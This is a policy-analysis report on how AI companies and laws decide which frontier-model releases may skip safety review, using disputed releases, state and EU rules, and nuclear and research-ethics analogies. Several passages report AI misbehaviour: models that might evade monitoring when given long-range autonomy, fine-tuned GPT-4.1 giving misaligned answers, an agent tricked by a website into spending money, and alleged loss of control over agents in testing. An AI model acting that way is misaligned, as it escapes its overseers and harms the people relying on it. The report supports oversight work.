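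The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This is closer to OpenAI's approach than to Anthropic's, because a new model is assessed even if it is no better than the last one. But whether an update needs an assessment depends on what the model can do, and it is debatable whether an unchanged model with a new tool has a new capability. OpenAI's third example addresses that situation more directly.

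### When OpenAI leaves a model report alone

A company can also skip work on a model that is already on the market. OpenAI's governance framework requires a Model Report on the risks of each covered model. At its six-monthly check of the reports on its most capable models, the company considers an update unnecessary in any of three situations:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
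- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice

The first condition concerns only the model, but the model's risks can rise for other reasons, such as attackers finding a way around its safeguards or OpenAI connecting it to more of its own systems. Under a separate rule for such events, OpenAI updates the report if something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. That rule should take priority over the six-monthly conditions, but this is not stated in the text.

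The second condition depends on a planned release. It is reasonable because staff could otherwise spend weeks updating a report on a model that customers are about to abandon. But plans change, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company had relied on that release to avoid updating another model's report, the exemption would have lost its justification while the old model remained in use. Such an exemption should expire on the planned release date, so that someone has to renew it or write the update.

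### Three disputed releases

#### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model, so there would be no separate card. When the company brought the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3. He said the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for a frontier model.

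Critics replied that GPT-4.1 was better than OpenAI's existing general models at some important tasks, especially coding. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, acknowledged that system cards were voluntary but regarded them as the industry's main transparency tool. Within days of the release, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than its predecessor GPT-4o after both were fine-tuned on insecure code. A model well short of the frontier can therefore still behave in ways its users would want to know about.

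Heidecke's argument supports a lighter review better than it supports publishing no card. If o3 was more capable and OpenAI had found it acceptable, GPT-4.1 was unlikely to cross a new capability threshold. But a comparison of intelligence is weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves or how easily users can get around its refusals. OpenAI could have published a two-page card with the comparison to o3 and the results of its ordinary safety tests.

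The missing card also does not show that OpenAI skipped its internal review, since a company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing. The dispute is best described as being about an exemption from publication. Finding out whether the model was also exempt from review would require the company's internal files. OpenAI was also changing its rules, and dated its new framework 15 April, the day after the release. That framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define the term, so the dispute over GPT-4.1 could recur under the new framework.

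#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model yet. It did not publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that experimental releases let Google put a model out in a limited form, gather feedback and improve it before a full launch. She said Google had already tested the model's safety and had specialists attack it.

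The argument for this practice is that early users find problems that testers miss, so a card written before those problems are known may soon be wrong. But the release was not very limited. Paying subscribers could use the model at once, and Google opened it to people with free accounts within days. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the transparency promises it had made at the Seoul summit. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments.

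The "experimental" label mattered because Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 required a safety case for a dangerous model before "general availability". If a product team can call a widely available model experimental, it can decide when the requirement applies. Nothing suggests that Google used the label to avoid a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rule based on how many people can use a model, and who they are, would be harder to avoid than one based on its label. For example, a company could treat any release to more than 1,000 outsiders as a full launch.

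#### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents and the first it treated as High capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI reviewed the model and issued a system card, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had left out safeguards its own framework required and had therefore broken California law.

The dispute was over the row of a table that covers models rated High in cybersecurity. One column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including strong protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and attaches no further condition to that item. But the neighbouring column, which explains the danger, describes models that could get past OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

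OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only if a model had both abilities. It said its tests and the judgement of experts, including the SAG, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and that it had relied on indirect tests for autonomy because it had no definitive one. The Midas Project read the list of safeguards literally and argued that OpenAI had to have them in place because the model was High.

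The watchdog's reading fits the text better. OpenAI attached conditions to other safeguards in the same table, such as requiring protection against misuse only before external deployment, so it could easily have added one about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical blog post on the 2025 revision, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, long before anyone had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI's reading fits the framework's purpose better. The framework matches safeguards to particular risks, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape monitoring.

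OpenAI decided the scope of a single safeguard if its interpretation was right, but in effect waived a requirement without calling it a waiver if the Midas Project was right. At the time, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whatever the legal answer, OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing its interpretation or amending the clause before it released the model.

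Anthropic handled some ambiguities in its policy more openly. In October 2024, it reported that it had replaced the tasks in one of its evaluations, although its policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, and that a set of evaluations had been three days late. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and rewrote the unclear passages. The disclosure gave readers a dated account of how the company had interpreted its rules, though a small lapse is much easier to admit than a breach that might lead to a lawsuit.

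### What the rule means and whether the risk has changed

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex involved two questions. The first was whether the safeguard clause applied only to models with long-range autonomy, which a lawyer is well equipped to answer by reading the clause alongside the rest of the document. The second was whether this model had long-range autonomy, which only people who had tested it could judge. The SAG's expertise helps with the second question but gives it no special authority on the first.

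OpenAI's published rules do not clearly assign anyone to decide which models can skip review. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model, but it is unclear whether the group can also interpret a particular safeguard clause. Anthropic's policy is clearer, because it has the Responsible Scaling Officer make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it.

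Whether the policy requires a review and whether a model adds risk are separate questions, and problems arise when people treat an answer to one as an answer to both. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, a legal opinion about the policy might have been taken as a judgment about risk. An engineer could make the opposite mistake by correctly judging that an update adds no risk, then skipping a review that the policy requires for every new model.

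A useful exemption request would therefore include short statements from two people. A lawyer or policy officer would say which clause applies and how they interpret it. A technical reviewer would say what has changed since the last review and whether the old results still hold. If either is unsure, the release goes to the review body.

### Who should be able to exempt a release?

The product team knows most about what has changed, and it should be able to make trivial fixes, such as correcting a typing error, without committee review. But its members lose time, and perhaps bonuses, if a review delays the launch. A company can let the team apply exemptions that the review body has defined in advance, such as "a change to the interface that gives the model no new tools, data or users". The team should not be able to create new exemptions or apply an existing one to a release that only nearly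 fits it.

Lawyers are somewhat independent of the launch schedule and are used to giving written opinions. OpenAI's legal department already oversees updates to the governance framework, so it could reasonably decide what a rule means. It would be poorly suited to deciding technical questions, such as whether a fine-tuned model can help someone make a weapon. A legal opinion that depends on the answer to such a question should name the technical reviewer who supplied it.

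The chief executive has the strongest formal claim to decide which models skip review. At OpenAI the executive can already accept residual risk, which seems a greater power than skipping a test. But accepting a risk is only meaningful if someone has first estimated it. Executives are usually trusted with the decision because they can weigh the danger against the benefits, which they can't do if they exempt a model from review and take on an unknown amount of risk. The chief executive should still be able to grant a waiver in an emergency if the review follows within a few days.

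Anthropic gives most of this authority to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, approves relevant releases together with the chief executive, and receives reports of violations. Staff know whom to ask and can get a quick answer. But an officer who wrongly exempts a release may later receive the complaint about it. Anthropic reduces this risk by letting staff report to other people, including a board member if the complaint concerns the officer. It also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

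The review body is best placed to decide doubtful technical cases because its members see many releases and can compare a new one with those they have already examined. They may become too cautious, since they are blamed for disasters but seldom for delays, or grant exemptions too readily when they are overworked. Both problems are easier to manage if one member can exempt simple updates within a day and refers only the hard cases to the full group.

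A board of directors is better suited to approving categories of exemption and looking for patterns in how staff use them than to deciding on individual updates, because it meets too rarely and most directors could not judge the evidence without help. It can also decide the few cases that depend on an argument a company might be tempted to abuse. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic required its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rested partly on a comparison with the risks that other developers create. The current text requires this only when the comparison plays a major role. Board approval would also suit any waiver for a model at the High or Critical level.

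### An example release under two companies' rules

Suppose a company approved a chat model in March, after finding it below OpenAI's High threshold in every area. In June it fine-tunes the model for shopping tasks and gives it a web browser and a payment tool. The company plans to offer this version (the "example release") first to 200 testers at one partner, an office-supplies retailer, for four weeks. Early results suggest that the underlying model is about as capable as before.

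Under OpenAI's rules, the product team could make a good argument for exempting the new weights, because the original model was below High and a fine-tuned version of such a model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. The new tools are a separate issue, because the framework also covers significant new features that make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Someone therefore has to check how the testers obtained the March results. Those results may still hold if the testers had already given the model a browser and a way to buy things, but if they tested only a chat window, the results provide little evidence about an agent that can spend money.

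The payment tool deserves particular attention because OpenAI, in describing how it assesses biological risk, gives ordering precursor materials over the internet as an example of the tool use it tests. An office-supplies retailer is unlikely to sell such materials, but a browser can reach other shops unless the company restricts it. The framework applies to any deployment, with no exception for trials, so the small number of testers doesn't exempt this one. The product team should send the case to the SAG, which would have good reason to require the automated evaluations and a Capabilities Report before the trial begins.

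Under Anthropic's rules, the answer would probably be different. They require a separate analysis only for the public deployment of a significantly more capable model. A trial with one partner is probably not public, and this model is no more capable than the last. The new tools alone do not trigger the requirement. The company could therefore begin the trial without publishing a new analysis. If it later launched the product to everyone, the next Risk Report would have to cover the product, possibly several months after the launch.

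The trial might still reach the Responsible Scaling Officer by another route, because Anthropic requires that officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. But someone would also have to judge whether a four-week test with 200 people counts as "major", and if it doesn't, the officer may not see the contract.

| Feature of the example release | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Anthropic's July 2026 policy |
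|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from a model below High | Ordinarily no additional safety measures | No separate analysis unless the model is significantly more capable |
| Browser and payment tool | In scope if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply | Not a trigger in themselves |
| Trial with one partner | No exception for small trials | Probably not a public deployment, but the officer reviews major contracts |
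| Who settles a doubt | SAG | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Likely result | Evaluations before the trial | Trial can begin without a new published analysis |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI's rule concerns internal testing and Anthropic's concerns a published analysis. Anthropic could test the agent thoroughly without having to publish anything, and its officers still approve relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment. Even so, one company's written policy could require new work before the trial when the other's does not.

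If the March model had been rated High for cyberattacks, OpenAI's presumption about fine-tuning would no longer apply, and the SAG would have to check whether safeguards designed for a chat window also worked for an agent with a browser. If the June training had made the model much better at working alone for long periods, Anthropic might have to produce a separate analysis as soon as it launched the product publicly.

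The most likely accident is that a dishonest website tricks the agent into spending, say, $40,000 of the retailer's money on goods that never arrive. That would be a serious failure for the partner, but the harm is far below the level that either policy addresses. So even if the release is ruled outside the frontier safety policy, the company would still have to do its ordinary security and product reviews.

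## What do laws and public agreements require?

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The EU's AI Act is also binding, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal measures of 2026 are voluntary.

### California's SB 53

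California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The act, whose text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties on internal review apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

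SB 53's computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a fine-tuned copy of a covered model is always covered. A distilled model, which is a small new model trained to imitate a large one, may not be covered, because its own training may fall well below the threshold and the definition does not clearly add the large model's computing to the total. Such a model could still be dangerous enough to fall under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

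#### What the published framework must cover

A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, and three of them bear directly on approval and exemption. The company has to describe:

- how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its processes
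- how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new public report

SB 53 does not require a review body, a named approver or a board vote. A company that let its chief executive make every decision could probably comply by saying so.

The company must then comply with what it has written. METR describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A statement that a company "may consult" outside testers, for example, is much harder to violate than a promise to give them two weeks with every model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gets its role from the Preparedness Framework, so whether bypassing the group would break the law may depend on how far the company's governance framework incorporates that document.

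#### When a release needs a public report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law does not specifically require the developer to name the approver or list any step it waived.

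SB 53 defines deployment more narrowly than OpenAI does. Under the law, deployment means making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. In the example release, the company may not need to publish anything if the main purpose of the retailer's trial is to find faults. But if the retailer is really using the shopping agent to buy its stock, the release should count as deployment even if the company calls it a test. The company would then have to decide, using criteria it wrote itself, whether the June version is substantially modified.

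A separate rule requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The rule covers even models that nobody plans to release. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

#### False statements about safety

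SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The ban could well apply if a company announced that its review body had approved a model when the body had approved only part of it. It fits the dispute between Sam Altman and Mira Murati less well. The ban is not limited to public statements, but it applies to statements by a developer, and a court might not treat one executive's message to another as a statement by the company. The good-faith exception also gives companies a reason to keep records, because a spokesperson can more easily show that a statement was reasonable if they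 relied on a signed exemption rather than a spoken remark.

#### Whistleblowers and penalties

California gives specific whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Other staff, such as a product engineer who notices a skipped review, may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

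Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must share these reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that a report need not go to an officer or director accused in it. This exception would matter in a case like Murati's, where the complaint concerns the chief executive.

The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. This is a small sum for a company with a major launch at stake. The publicity and legal disclosure from a lawsuit could cost it more.

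### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, according to Georgetown University's CSET. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Act's requirements for these models began to apply in August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission could fine model providers from August 2026.

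#### The Model Report

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Under it, a company gives the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and finish the full one within 15 business days. The report describes the model, its evaluations, its safeguards and any outside evaluators' findings.

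The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to proceed. The last item is closer to a record of approval than anything in SB 53, but a company could answer it by describing a process without naming who made the decision.

#### Who is responsible and what they must keep

The Code requires companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the risk management works. The Code's examples include a board committee for oversight, senior executives as owners, a chief risk officer for support and monitoring, and internal audit for assurance. This structure closely resembles the three lines of defence used in banking. The company chooses who fills the four roles, none of which carries a specific power to exempt a model.

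Companies have to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The records should cover key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, which would naturally include a decision to treat a model as exempt. A company can keep them in different places as long as it can assemble them when the AI Office asks. That makes compliance easier, but an investigator could have to reconstruct how a model was approved from emails and test logs.

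#### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code lets a company do less work on a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. This is the clearest published rule allowing a company to rely on an earlier review. The company applies it separately to each systemic risk, so a model may qualify for less work on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

The company first needs a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions:

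1. The reference model has completed the Code's full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

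The alternative in the first condition is a weakness, because a model from early 2025 can serve as the standard without having gone through the Code's assessment. The third condition limits this weakness only if someone looks for the grounds it describes.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model. Three more conditions apply:

1. The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
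2. The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks. The company may disregard a small gain that does not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or "affordances" could foreseeably increase the risk, and the company has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown. Affordances include the tools and access that a model has.

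Lightweight benchmarks take little enough compute to run on every update, so the company has some results to use when deciding whether a model needs further testing. The company must also allow a wide enough margin for measurement error and missing information.

The last condition matters most. To defend GPT-4.1 under the Code, OpenAI would have had to consider whether it was more inclined to misbehave than o3, as well as comparing the two models' intelligence and features. In the example release, the shopping agent might pass the benchmark condition easily, but its browser and payment tool are new affordances, so the company would have to show that they don't increase any of the systemic risks for which it claims the exemption.

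A model that qualifies still needs a Model Report, which must justify the claim that it qualifies by explaining how both models meet their conditions. The company is excused from outside evaluation of that risk, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and from some updates to its reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a qualifying model.

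If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because users discover a dangerous ability, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. An exemption can therefore expire even if the exempted model hasn't changed. Six months is a long time if the danger is serious and people are already using both models.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendment in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that revenue replaced computing as the test for a large developer, and Fisher Phillips puts the threshold at $500 million.

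New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days. The final New York law dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Audits would have been more useful than whistleblower protections for finding releases that skipped review, since an auditor can look for cases that no employee has noticed or dared to report.

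The negotiated fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in earlier versions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act and could conceivably use that power to ask for clearer records of exemptions.

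### Voluntary federal review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the federal government and "trusted partners" early access to frontier models. The order disclaims any intention to create a licensing or preclearance system, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). PBS News reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) that the government can examine a model's national security risks for up to a month before its public release. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that declines does not need an exemption.

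Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy may be justified for test questions about weapons, but it is harder to justify for the rules on which models the government expects to see. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a model released without government review fell outside the framework or its developer declined the review.

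The government had already been testing models under separate agreements with developers. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The evaluations give the government its own evidence of what a model can do, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

### The White House Accord

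The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026, deals more with how companies govern themselves. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text suggests lawmakers might later turn the steps into law.

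The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
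| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan notes that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract and then argue for months about what the auditor may see.

The choice of auditor also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. OpenAI's embedded assessors specialise in testing models. Checking whether every release went through the required approval is a different job, and it also requires access to decision records.

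### Does anyone have legal power to grant an exemption?

None of these measures names a person who may exempt a model from internal review, so each company can decide whether to name one. The closest thing to a legally required review of every model is a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when California cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. If "each model" is meant literally, OpenAI has little room to decide that a model falls outside the committee's review.

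| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who may exempt a model? | Must the company write down its reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Binding and in force | The company decides | It must publish general criteria for a substantial modification, with no separate duty to explain each exemption |
| EU AI Act and Code | The Act is binding, and the Code is a voluntary way to comply | The company decides | Yes, in the Model Report, if it claims that a model is similarly safe or safer |
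| RAISE Act | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 | The company decides | No specific duty to record an exemption |
| June 2026 executive order | In effect, with voluntary participation | Developers may decline | No duty, since taking part is optional |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with the first deadline on 31 December | The company decides | No specific commitment |

The Code's requirement for a written justification would have helped with the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. OpenAI would have had to identify the earlier model and explain why Turbo was no riskier, so an unsupported reference to the legal department would not have been enough. But the Code requires a justification only when a company openly claims the exemption, so nobody will write one if staff release a model without noticing that a review is due.

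### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The law's first public test could have come in February, when a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating it with GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied (Fortune, 2026). The state took formal action only after the Hugging Face breach, when it announced an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

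The state sued on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows public officials to act against a public nuisance.

The suit alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and the security of its test environments. Its opening allegations present the policy violations as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. They don't identify the policies or include a claim that OpenAI breached the framework it published under SB 53, so they don't directly test whether a company must obey its published framework. SB 53 could still enter the case, because a violation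 of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The state may have chosen the older laws because they fit the facts better. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets the same high threshold for deaths and damage as OpenAI's governance framework, and the Hugging Face breach fell far below it. The state can claim nuisance or deception without proving that the breach might have reached that threshold.

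In November, four private advocacy organisations took a similar approach, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They are asking for court orders rather than money. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties.

The state's complaint also shows how hard it can be to get internal records, even with a subpoena. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the California Attorney General, the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is right, investigators had not yet received the internal messages and decision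 records that would show who allowed the tests.

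## How should an exemption be recorded?

A good exemption record lets someone who was not involved find out, a year later, who decided that a release could skip review and why. AI companies promise to document their reviews, but their published policies contain little about recording a decision to skip one. Nuclear plants, universities and medical device makers have dealt with a similar problem for decades.

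### What AI companies promise to write down

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to document relevant reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the group's decision and reasoning. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks. Each promise covers only models within its framework's scope. If a product team is sure that an update is out of scope, it has no reason to send the SAG a report, and neither promise results in a document.

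The promises cover doubtful cases better, because the SAG rules on them and would presumably document its ruling like any other decision. But the leadership can decide without the SAG, and the framework includes no promise to file the leadership's reasons. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but this would not cover a minor update or a trial with one partner.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for its computer systems. For models at the High level, staff must authorise, document, test and approve every change to systems, applications and infrastructure before it goes live, and keep comprehensive records. Staff might therefore keep a better record of a change to a server than of a decision to exempt the model running on it from safety review. The server records could later show when a version went live, but not why staff thought it could go live without a review.

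Anthropic publishes more about which models it has examined. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report and includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models. The part on misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2", and covers the others in about a page, so readers can see roughly which models the company examined most closely. Anthropic's policy is to analyse models that are significantly more capable or riskier, but it does not appear to require a record when the company finds that a model is neither. Similarly, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework apparently does not require a note explaining why an updated version did not need an assessment.

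Any of these companies may keep private notes of such decisions. But if the policy does not require a note, omitting one breaks no rule, and an auditor who finds none cannot tell whether someone forgot to write one or nobody made the decision.

Wallstreetcn reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and that OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case. The guidelines do not cover releases, but a company could treat exemptions the same way.

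### How nuclear plants record changes that need no approval

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after writing the safety reports behind 12 launches, wants frontier labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Even nuclear plants do not ask for approval of every change. Under the US rule 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's operator decides whether a change needs prior permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The present version dates from a final rule in the Federal Register (1999), and the current text is in *Changes, tests, and experiments* in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

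The operator compares the change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and evaluates the accidents it might suffer. *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* sets out three steps:

1. Staff check whether the change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence, and whether another regulation or process already controls it.
2. They screen the change by asking whether it would adversely affect what the plant's systems, structures and components are designed to do. If it would not, they can stop, but they must still document the decision in as much detail as its importance for safety warrants.
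3. Otherwise they write an evaluation against eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, the operator has to obtain a licence amendment before going ahead.

An AI company could turn the eight criteria into six questions about a release that it hopes to exempt.

| The operator needs an amendment if the change would | Question for an AI release |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already evaluated | Could the release make a harm in the earlier review more likely or more severe? |
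| Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety | Could it make a safeguard fail more often, or make the failure matter more? |
| Make a different type of accident possible | Does it open a route to severe harm that the earlier review did not consider? |
| Make possible a malfunction with a different result | Could a safeguard fail in a way that nobody has examined? |
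| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Has the model reached a capability threshold, or has anyone moved the threshold? |
| Depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis | Have testers changed the tests or the way they draw out the model's abilities? |

The last question is easy to overlook. If testers switch to an easier test for dangerous abilities, scores will rise and they may worry for no reason, while a harder test can make a more dangerous model look no worse than its predecessor. A nuclear operator may adjust part of its method without an amendment if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to a different method without an amendment only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose.

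The rule covers procedures as well as equipment, including the operator response times that the safety analysis depends on. For an AI company, halving the team that investigates misuse alerts would be a change of this kind, even if the model stayed the same. The rule also covers tests and experiments that use equipment outside the limits in the safety report. An AI policy with a similar clause would have applied to the GPT-4 test in India, no matter how few people took part.

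The operator must keep a written evaluation of why the change did not need an amendment. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises the evaluation. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changed procedures, tests and experiments for five years.

NRC guidance (2001) does not require operators to duplicate a review when another regulation already controls a change. An AI company with two overlapping frameworks could also skip the duplicate review, provided that each record named the framework the company had applied.

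### Why researchers should not exempt their own studies

The US rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, exempt several kinds of low-risk study, including many anonymous surveys, from full review by an ethics board. The rules do not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. The federal Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the rules, recommends in its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* that researchers not have the authority to decide whether their own studies are exempt, because of the potential conflict of interest. Universities commonly have the ethics board's staff decide.

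The researcher describes the study, and the decision-maker compares the description with the categories in the rules. The record is typically the application and a letter that names the category. The university keeps both, and the federal office can ask for them if it investigates.

In 2015 the government proposed an online tool that would have let researchers answer questions about their study and rely on the result as their exemption, but it left the tool out of the final rule in 2017. The tool would have been quick and consistent, but its answers would have depended on how accurately researchers described their own studies. An AI company's launch questionnaire will have the same problem. A product manager who does not think of a web browser as a significant new feature will tick "no" and immediately receive an exemption.

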